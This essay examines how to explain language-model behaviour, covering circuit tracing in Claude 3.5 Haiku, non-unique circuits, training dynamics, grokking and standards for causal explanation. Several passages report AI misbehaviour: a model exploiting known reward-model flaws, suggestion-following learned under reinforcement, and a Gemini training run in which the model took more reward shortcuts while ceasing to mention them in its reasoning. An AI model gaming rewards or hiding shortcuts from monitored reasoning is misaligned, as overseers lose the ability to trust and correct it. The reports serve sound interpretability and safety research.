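The first losses come from the replacement network. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best one for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the model completed correctly but not too confidently, and it predicted the same next token as the model half the time. Haiku's replacement network had an error of 21.7% in reproducing the neurons' contributions, where zero would be perfect. When researchers trace a single prompt, they correct for this error by adding "error nodes", which have no interpretation. In one test, Haiku refused a request written in scrambled letters that asked for malware. Nearly everything in the trace at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers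 couldn't find out what led to the refusal.

The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it shows information moving from one position to another but doesn't explain why the model moved it. When Haiku chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the trace led back to option B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Traces normally leave out inactive features too, although a model may invent an answer because something has suppressed the features that would make it decline.

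Discarding the less influential features typically makes a trace ten times smaller, but loses a further fifth or so of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of features often remain, so the researchers wrote the short chain from Dallas to Austin by hand as a summary.

The researchers confirmed the Texas step in the original model, so none of this casts much doubt on it. It does make it risky to conclude anything from what a trace doesn't contain. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand models completely by breaking them into parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a later shift towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months, and towards other levels of description.

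### Is the mechanism necessary?

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding a model's behaviour requires knowing its internal mechanisms. They compare someone who knows only that a model is usually right to someone consulting an oracle, who has a reason to believe the next answer but no explanation of it. A model that handles new cases must have learned some structure from its training data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard its internal computation as an implicit explanation that researchers can extract.

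*Faithfulness* is a strict standard for explaining a model's internal mechanism. A faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and its intermediate steps also match the model's activity layer by layer. If a model adds numbers by matching them to similar sums, an explanation in which it carries digits is unfaithful, even if both methods give the same answer to every sum anyone tries.

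This seems right for the question of whether Haiku inferred its answer about Dallas or remembered it, but it is too strong as a claim about behaviour in general. OpenAI partly explained its models' habit of mentioning goblins by finding a reward that favoured creature words, without identifying any component that produces them. Explaining *how* a model produces an output requires the mechanism, but people also want to know other things about it.

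To count as mechanistic at all, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, an explanation must meet four requirements. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add criteria for choosing between explanations that pass. They give most weight to simplicity, to success with observations made after someone proposed the explanation, and to being *hard to vary*, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They measure the last of these with a score:

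score of explanation E = log P(data | E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. Suppose a researcher claims that a model adds by carrying digits, and then finds sums that the model gets wrong. Including the exception "except when a number contains a 7" might fit the data better, but it also complicates the explanation. If the researcher can keep making exceptions that improve the score, the original explanation was poor.

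### Several circuits, one behaviour

Many explanations can fit the same network, which makes it harder to choose between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the possibilities by brute force. One network, with two middle layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers ran each of its sub-networks with everything else removed, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as simple logical operations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

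The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different logical functions. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. It computes OR if we treat any output above 0 as "true", and AND if we treat only 2 as "true". How we interpret later neurons will rule out some combinations of readings, but evidently not enough to leave only one.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for it. They tested two algorithms for XOR, one based on "either input but not both" and the other on "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They changed the network's activity and checked whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so testing by intervention did not leave a single explanation either.

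The problem grew with network size. As the researchers widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar case in which two independent research teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations that both seemed valid.

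Language models may be less ambiguous than these toy networks because they have to do many things at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four tasks, the number of explanations fell with each added task. But they point out that researchers still have to show that the problem disappears in large models. They also suggest stricter tests. Running a circuit alone shows that it can produce the behaviour, but not that the whole network relies on it, so researchers should also have to justify leaving out each of the other parts.

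A different reply is that we don't need a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) criticises the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and none of these descriptions is *the* mechanism. This is a good reason to use several levels of description, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who held the question and the type of description fixed and still found contradictory accounts.

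An engineer may not care which explanation is correct, provided that the chosen one predicts what the model does. It should matter more to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think there is a single ideal explanation to which the others should be faithful. Matching explanations to the model's activity won't always identify the ideal one, because "AND" and "OR" can describe the same activity in the same neuron. Broad claims are safer than detailed ones. For example, if every circuit that fits Haiku's answer includes a step that represents Texas, the claim that Haiku used such a step doesn't depend on which circuit is correct. However, nobody can list all the circuits in a model of that size to check that they all include it.

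### What counts as a part?

Even if a circuit were unique, we would still have to choose how to divide it into parts, and Franklin-Hall argues that the standards philosophers have proposed for this choice are too loose. Her example is a nerve cell that releases a chemical signal when it receives one. Textbooks explain this with channels in the cell's membrane that open and let charged particles through. We could instead cut the cell into four equal lengths and say that the first quarter changes the state of the second, and so on. This account is true and describes causes, but it explains almost nothing. Each quarter also passes the mutual manipulability test, because interfering with the quarter can change what the cell does, and stimulating the cell changes what the quarter does.

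The same problem arises for a language model. If its 32 layers are divided into four blocks of eight, each block will pass both conditions for the Dallas question. The test can exclude irrelevant parts, but it doesn't determine how to divide up the rest. Franklin-Hall considers further standards, such as whether scientists can detect a part by independent methods or whether its properties are stable, and finds that the quarters meet those too. She also rejects the view that good parts are simply the ones scientists use, since that would not explain why scientists are right to use them.

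The Dallas experiment suggests a partial answer. Copying the first block's entire output from the Oakland run would also produce "Sacramento", but only because this amounts to giving the model the Oakland prompt. Swapping the Texas features for the California ones changes the state and little else, so it shows where the model represents the state. On this view, good parts are those that let us change one relevant thing at a time. Williams and colleagues similarly judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so which parts are good will depend on the question.

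A further problem is that features come from a second network with its own random starting weights. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can divide up its activity differently, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this instability among their failings. The number of features also matters, because larger sets tend to contain narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

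Such differences can be harmless. One of the Texas features in the Dallas trace responds to text about the state's law and government, and another set of features might have divided Texas up differently. Lindsey and colleagues treated all their Texas features as a group. If intervening on the corresponding group from a second set also changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the two sets would differ in little more than labels. But a researcher who presents a single feature as *the* model's concept of Texas can't dismiss the differences this way.

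Neurons don't depend on a second network. They also plainly exist inside the model, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, whereas it is debatable whether a replacement network's features do. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because of *superposition*, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one much-studied image model had seemed interpretable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that 99% to 100% of them are interpretable after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis.

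*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can predict their activity. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much less interpretable than features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) may disagree partly because they measured something different. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, they looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in an open Llama model is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John"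 in both cases, which connects two otherwise unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a single neuron is seldom the whole explanation.

Some findings also depend less than others on the choice of units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through neurons instead of features. On the same task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, it found small groups of neurons that carry out particular steps, such as identifying the state. Changing those neurons' activity could change the model's answer. A mechanism found with both kinds of unit is more credible than one that depends on a particular set of features.

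Agreeing on the units wouldn't settle how they are connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features have to share a limited number of channels between layers, so a network can contain strong connections between features that are never active together. Those connections would appear in a diagram of the whole network even though they do nothing useful.

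### Why this circuit?

Even a perfect diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku would explain only how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", not why it has both a two-step route and a shortcut when either alone could have given the right answer. It also wouldn't show which training examples were responsible, because two models with identical weights have identical diagrams even if they learned the same habit from different training examples.

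The gap is clearer in another case from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a model that its developers had deliberately trained to get high scores from scoring systems with known flaws. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The trace contained a weak route to "chocolate" through features that represent the flaws, and several stronger routes from features for other aspects of cooking, such as herbs. Suppressing the features for the flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak route still affected the answer.

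The features for the flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tied these features to the assistant character because this was the simplest mechanism. That may well be right, but tracing the finished model's computation cannot confirm why training produced one mechanism rather than another. There is also no agreed theory of how training produces circuits. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with the idea that circuits compete to survive training, much as organisms do, and came to think that the harder problem is to say where one circuit ends and another begins. Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion is easier to test than a general theory. Researchers could train the model again with the flaws tied to particular topics, so that a constant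 link to the assistant would no longer be the simplest mechanism, and see whether the link still formed.

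## What does the optimisation process explain?

The model that answered "Chocolate" could have earned the same scores with a different mechanism, such as one that took account of the scoring flaws only when they were relevant. Its training data and rewards did not determine which mechanism it would acquire. The same is true in much simpler cases. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 3. The rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit perfectly, but for an input of 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10.

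Both rules fit the three training examples equally well, so the examples can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other. The explanation has to cite the network's design or the training process. A training process's *inductive bias* is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### What networks learn first

Many networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Biderman and colleagues describe research in which networks first learned how categories differ on average, then how pairs of quantities vary together, and later subtler statistics. Very early in training, a language model's predictions reflect how common each word is, and soon afterwards which words tend to appear together in pairs, then in threes. This order holds across models of different sizes and designs.

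Networks may learn simple patterns first because training itself favours simplicity. Biderman and colleagues raise another possibility, that networks first learn whatever patterns occur most often, and simple patterns happen to be more common in natural data. The order of learning would then be due largely to the data. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making artificial data in which a complicated pattern occurs more often than a simple one, and seeing which the network learns first.

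The order of training examples can also matter. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, describes an early lesson from training networks on informal social media text, where the natural plan was to begin with more regular text such as the *Wall Street Journal*. She found that starting with an easy task causes trouble in larger-scale training, because the model settles on an easy solution and then memorises the exceptions. She adds that early events sometimes don't matter when one expects them to.

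### Paths and equilibria

We can explain why a marble is at the bottom of a bowl without knowing where someone dropped it. Elliott Sober called this an *equilibrium explanation* in a 1983 paper. An equilibrium explanation shows that most starting points lead to the same result, whereas a *path explanation* cites the steps that led to it.

Sober's example was R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation has 20 males and 80 females, who together have 160 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, selection favours daughters in the same way. We can explain the equal numbers without knowing what the ratio was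 a thousand generations ago.

Sober concluded that an equilibrium explanation is not causal, because it doesn't describe the events that produced the result. On Woodward's interventionist view, such an explanation can still describe causes. If raising a son took twice as much of the parents' resources as raising a daughter, Fisher's reasoning implies that the population would settle at two daughters for every son. Changing the relative resources needed would change that final ratio, even though changing the starting ratio would not.

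Both kinds of explanation apply to training. The one-weight model that had to be as close as possible to 1, 2, 3 and 10 reaches 4 whether gradient descent starts from −50 or 100, provided the steps aren't too large. If the loss is instead (θ² − 1)², it is lowest at both 1 and −1. With small steps, gradient descent reaches 1 if it starts from 0.1 and −1 if it starts from −0.1. To explain why this model ended at 1 rather than −1, we have to say where it started.

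Repeating a real network's training from many starting points shows which kind of explanation applies. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, the preferences that student models picked up depended heavily on the starting weights, so these preferences need a path explanation.

### When a task allows few solutions

A large network has many possible solutions, but an equilibrium explanation can still work if they all share the property we want to explain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a difficult task can explain why a system has a certain structure, because few other structures could perform it.

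Cao and Yamins's main evidence comes from networks that learned to categorise objects in images. The networks' internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in several areas of the primate visual system, although the networks had not been trained on brain recordings. Predictions for a given brain area were less accurate when they came from untrained networks or from layers that corresponded to other areas. Cao and Yamins think these results would be a remarkable coincidence unless the networks and the brain had reached similar solutions, and they think this happened because the task allowed few others.

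They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. A network that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs is much more constrained than one that only has to distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background. By this definition, the harder task can't have more solutions than the easier one, but its solutions could still be very different from each other. Any similarity between them has to be established by experiment, as the comparison with the brain attempts to do.

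This kind of explanation suits general abilities better than verbal habits. A model has to capture subject-verb agreement to predict English well, but it doesn't have to prefer goblins to dragons in its metaphors. Cao and Yamins accept that when many dissimilar solutions exist, the one we observe is "mostly an accident of history", and that in a sense there is then no "why". That seems too strong, because an accident of history still has causes that a path explanation can cite.

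### A formula for fit and complexity

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, can be used to calculate which of two solutions is more probable given the data. It describes *Bayesian* learning, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and shifts probability towards those that predict the data well. A solution's probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that implement it. One solution can therefore be more probable than another either because it fits the data better or because a wider range of weights implements it.

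With a large number of examples, n, the theory gives each solution a score called its *free energy*:

F = nL + λ ln n

L is the solution's average loss per example, λ measures its complexity, and ln is the natural logarithm. The probability of a solution is proportional to e^(−F), so solutions with lower scores are more probable.

The complexity λ depends on how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as data accumulate. With n examples, the data can distinguish average losses that differ by roughly 1/n. If a model has one weight and the loss rises with the square of that weight's distance from its best value, the values whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum span a range proportional to n^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance, it is flatter near the minimum, the range is proportional to n^(−1/4), and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the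 loss adds nothing to λ, so models with the same number of weights can differ in complexity.

Now suppose that a complicated solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is higher by 20. It gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 20 ln n through its complexity:

| Examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
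| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 30,000 | 300 | 206 | Complicated |

The preference changes near n = 19,800, and the change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. At 19,000 examples the simple solution is more than a thousand times as probable as the complicated one, and by 20,600 the reverse is true. The switch depends on the number of examples. They may all be of the same kind, and no single one would be responsible, so attribution that scores examples one at a time could easily miss the cause.

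The formula idealises training. It leaves out smaller terms and random fluctuations, which matter less as n grows, and it assumes that the examples are independent draws from an unchanging source. More seriously, it describes Bayesian learning, which takes account of every possible setting of the weights, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. A network may keep a simple solution long after the formula favours a complicated one, because no series of small downhill steps connects them. The formula therefore gives an equilibrium explanation, which applies to a real network only if training could realistically have reached either solution.

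### Grokking

Networks sometimes switch from one solution to another. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a general rule. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic with remainders, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. One network trained on half the entries in a division table. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, but showed little ability to work out the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to master them.

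The training data stayed the same throughout, and the network already fitted them, so neither new examples nor a poor fit can explain the switch. Power and colleagues found that *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was especially helpful. Once a network has memorised its examples, training can hardly improve the fit, but weight decay still pushes the network towards solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights.

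In a 2023 paper, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned addition of this kind. They found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations. This mechanism developed gradually while the network still failed on new sums. Accuracy on those sums jumped only later, as training removed the remaining memorised answers. In their experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint.

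Grokking needs both kinds of explanation. The preference for smaller weights can explain why the network ended with a general rule rather than memorised answers, since it would favour the rule from many starting points. To explain why the rule took 100,000 steps to show rather than 1,000, we have to describe the path of training, in which the network memorised answers quickly and developed the rotations slowly.

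The free-energy formula can help answer the first of these questions but not the second. Both solutions fit the training examples, so their values of nL are almost equal, and the formula favours whichever has the lower λ. If the solution with the lower λ is the general rule, this explains where training ends up. But n is the number of training examples, which did not increase, and the formula doesn't include the number of training steps.

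Larger models also sometimes improve suddenly, for instance when they form circuits for continuing a repeated pattern. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a dispute over whether sudden new abilities are real. Some researchers attribute the jumps to measures such as accuracy, which give no credit for partial progress. Others have found that sharp jumps remain under more gradual measures. Nanda and colleagues' network shows that a jump in accuracy can be real even when the mechanism behind it develops smoothly.

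### The recipe or the result?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we understand how a network is trained far better than we understand the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. In their view, people can understand a system only if they can describe it compactly. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Much of what a network learns about the world is just as hard to describe compactly. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts.

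They add that someone who knows the training recipe can change it to build other networks, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already performs. This is a good argument for studying training if we want to understand networks in general, but it is less helpful when we want to explain one network's behaviour. The same 100 lines of code could produce a model that writes about goblins or one that never mentions them, so understanding the code can't by itself explain the difference. We also don't have to compress a whole network to understand one thing it does. Lindsey and colleagues learned a good deal about how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin" while most of the model remained unexplained.

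In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of training to emerge, which they call "learning mechanics". They point out that researchers know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record every weight and gradient, so the only difficulty is complexity. They compare their theory to physics and the study of a network's mechanisms to biology, and think each will support the other. However, the theory would mainly describe broad averages, such as how well a network performs overall, and could do so successfully without helping to explain a specific behaviour like the goblins.

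Saphra objects more specifically to studying only finished models. Her article *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares many explanations of network behaviour to "How the Leopard Got His Spots", a story that gives an animal's trait a pleasing origin without any knowledge of evolution. Something inside a network may look important but be left over from early training, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect that never had a use.

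One of her examples concerns image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though the neurons seem necessary for recognising cats. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that identified these neurons as a remnant of early training.

A defender of mechanistic explanation can reply that this experiment changed the training, not the finished network. A network may use its cat neurons even if a network that never developed them would perform better. To find out whether a trained network uses them, we have to intervene on that network.

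Saphra doubts that such interventions are enough. If switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron may help the model handle French, or it may just interact strongly with much of the rest of the network. She recommends checking saved versions of the model from earlier in training, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. In one language model, an internal structure reflecting grammar developed first, and the model then quickly improved on difficult grammatical questions.

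But two things can appear together because something else caused both. Biderman and colleagues report that the researchers tested for this by changing when the grammatical structure developed, and so confirmed that the structure led to the improvement. That is much better evidence than the timing alone. The experiment also required someone to identify the structure inside the network, so the study of training depended on the study of mechanisms.

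Saphra grants that some claims don't depend on knowing a model's training history, such as the claim that certain neurons respond to a certain property. The same is true of the result of swapping Texas features for California ones in Haiku, which would stand whatever we learned about Haiku's training. Studying training could show whether other models would develop the same step, and what would have prevented it.

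Biderman and colleagues want AI research to focus on that kind of question. They argue that a science of AI should first predict a model's properties from its training plan, then correct training when it is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the intended properties. They say most developers currently wait until a model misbehaves and then patch it. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men in response to prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which did not change the model's bias.

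Changing the training images would not have been straightforward either. Suppose a developer wants a model to draw women in 40% of its pictures of some profession. Making women 40% of the people shown in that profession in the training data is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that reliably produces the intended share. The data clearly affect the result, but we can't say what data to use without an account of how training on them shapes the model.

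Their critics object that AI companies already make progress by trial and error, and that people need protection from harmful models before any such theory is ready. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick repairs are often necessary, but argue that a theory would make repairs more reliable, since a fix that works on one model often fails on the next. So far, the theory's clearest success is in forecasting a model's overall loss from its size and the computing power used to train it. It is still far from forecasting particular behaviours.

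### Same training, different models

A model's behaviour is especially hard to predict if it depends on chance. Saphra and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and found that the models fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that the models had ended training in different valleys of the loss. However, some runs might just have been slower than others, in which case all the models would have reached the same cluster with more training.

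To find out whether models were stuck in their clusters, the researchers looked at versions saved during training. The models most typical of a cluster became more firmly part of it over time, which suggests that they were stuck. Some other models moved to the better cluster. Chance therefore had a lasting effect on some runs and only a temporary one on others, which the researchers could not have discovered from the finished models alone.

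Biderman and colleagues cite similar findings in other settings. Differences between seeds can be large when a model is close to gaining a new ability, and models that behave differently may also have different internal mechanisms. In other cases, versions of a model share the same broad mechanism, but different neurons carry it out. An explanation that cites a particular neuron in one model may therefore not help explain another.

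When results vary like this, the training process explains how likely a behaviour was, but not why a particular model has it. In the earlier example, a company trained twenty models with different seeds, and three picked up a habit. If another training method would have given the habit to twelve of them, the choice of method helps to explain why the rate was 15% rather than 60%. It doesn't explain why run 7 has the habit and run 8 does not, because the company used the same method for both. The 15% is also uncertain, since three models out of twenty is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%.

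The two runs had different seeds, but this is a poor explanation because we can't use it to predict what any other seed would do. The company could learn more by taking copies of run 7 saved at different points and continuing to train each one several times, with the remaining examples in a new order each time. If copies from step 1,000 developed the habit only occasionally and copies from step 5,000 almost always did, something between those steps had made the habit likely. Researchers could then look for what had changed inside the model.

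Researchers can also use differences between seeds to test proposed mechanisms. If an internal structure and a behaviour occur together across hundreds of models trained in the same way, the link is probably not peculiar to one model. Researchers have done this with small models, but it is much harder with the largest, because outsiders seldom get versions saved during training, let alone a second run.

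### Habits that come along with the reward

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward was never meant to encourage. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* using the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. They treat a model's possible answers as the population. Training makes some answers more probable and others less, and any trait that is more common among the answers that become more probable will spread.

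Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then:

change in the trait's rate = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s)

The right-hand side is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability on average. The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes as the model changes. That term is zero here because whether an answer contains a given word does not depend on the model.

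Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are playful. Goblins appear in 16% of the playful answers and 4% of the others, so the overall rate is 10%. A reward for playfulness then raises the share of playful answers to 60%, so ω is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for playful answers and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the others. The average of ω × s is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.112, and subtracting 1 × 0.10 leaves a rise of 1.2 percentage points. Goblins become more common although the reward depends only on playfulness, which may be what happened at OpenAI.

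Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were correct during training, from 10% to 90%. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every suggestion in a separate test where all of them were wrong. The equation closely matched how this tendency grew.

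That match is to be expected, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Apart from sampling error, it would hold for any change in the model, whatever the cause. It also requires the model's probabilities after the training step, so it can't be used to predict the change. The explanation for why the habit grew has to come from the set-up, in which following a suggestion that is usually right is an easy way for a weak model to earn the reward.

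Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Separating the pressures would come closer to a causal explanation than measuring their total effect.

### Silent shortcuts

An accident at Google shows how a change to the reward can alter what a model reveals about its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers.

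The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the results do not measure Gemini 4 Argon. During training, explicit mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

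If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect less discussion of each shortcut rather than fewer mentioned shortcuts.

A model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Only the second would keep whatever score the shortcuts earned, so it isn't surprising that training favoured it. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the part of training that applied the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though the two runs may differ in other ways too. Google cites the accident as an example of why it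 doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The comparison explains why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts, but not what happens inside the model when it takes one without mentioning it. The model might still represent the shortcut as it did before but leave it out of the text, or it might have learned to take the shortcut without representing it that way. Researchers could investigate this by finding features that are active when the model describes a shortcut and checking whether they are also active when it takes one without saying so.

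## What makes one cause a better explanation than another?

Cutting the power to OpenAI's data centre halfway through training would have prevented the goblins. By the interventionist test, the electricity supply was a cause of them, along with the reward, the example data and the starting weights, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. The test identifies causes but doesn't rank them. Woodward later described three standards that help to rank them. *Stability* is how widely the link between cause and effect holds, *proportionality* is whether we describe the cause with the right amount of detail, and *specificity* is how finely changes in the cause control the effect.

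### Stability

A causal link is stable if it continues to hold when other circumstances change. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets and in different environments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) imagine a gene that makes people take risks, and a woman with the gene, Mary, who went bungee-jumping yesterday. The link between the gene and bungee-jumping is less stable, because it holds only for people who can afford to bungee-jump and live near somewhere that offers it. The link between the gene and risk-taking holds wherever there is some risk to take, so it gives a better explanation.

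Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can be more stable. It has more *breadth* if it holds in more circumstances, like the claim about risk-taking. It gives more *guidance* if it states a condition that the link depends on. For example, "high cholesterol causes heart disease" fails for people whose cholesterol is high-density, which is largely harmless. Replacing "cholesterol" with "low-density cholesterol" shows which patients to worry about, without extending the claim to any more patients.

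Subliminal learning is a similar case. Training a student model on number lists from a teacher model that favours cats can make the student favour cats too, but this link is unstable because it mostly fails when the student starts from different weights. Adding the condition "if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher" helps readers predict when the link will hold, but doesn't make it hold in more cases.

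Causes close to the effect tend to have more breadth. Pregnancy can block an artery in the lung by causing a blood clot, but smoking can cause clots too, so the link from clots to blockages holds in more circumstances than the link from pregnancy to blockages. Likewise, if some component of a student model makes it answer "cat", that component will presumably do so whether the model learned the preference from number lists or from essays praising cats. Internal mechanisms have this advantage as causes, but it may not extend beyond one model, since another model may produce the same behaviour with different neurons.

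### Proportionality

A proportional description of a cause includes what made a difference to the effect and leaves out what didn't. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second and breaks a window that would have broken at any speed above 3 metres per second. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) considers it too detailed to explain the break by saying that the rock was travelling at 3.8 metres per second. It is better to say that the rock was travelling faster than 3 metres per second.

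Training documents often need to be assessed as a group too. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents, 200 of which contain repeated sequences, and learns to continue such sequences if at least 50 documents contain them. Removing any one document leaves at least 199 with repeated sequences, so the model still learns the skill and every document scores zero. Removing all 200 would prevent the model from learning it. An influence function would not show this either, because it also considers one document at a time.

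Votes can be redundant in the same way. If a measure needs only one of two votes to pass and both people vote for it, changing either vote alone makes no difference. Blanchard explains that interventionists usually count a vote as a cause if it would have made a difference in suitable other circumstances, such as the other person voting against. By this standard, each of the 200 documents is a cause, because if 150 of the others had been missing, removing it would have left only 49. The remaining 800 documents are still not causes.

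A list of 200 documents, none of which was necessary, is still a poor explanation. We could instead divide the credit among them. If we add the documents in random order, the skill becomes possible with the 50th that contains a repeated sequence. Each of the 200 is equally likely to be that document, so each gets 1/200 of the credit, which game theorists call its Shapley value. But each would get the same share if the skill required only one such document, or all 200.

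The proportional cause is that the set as a whole had at least 50 documents with repeated sequences. From this we can tell which changes to the data would have mattered. The model would still have learned the skill if 150 of the 200 documents had been removed, but not if 151 had.

### Specificity

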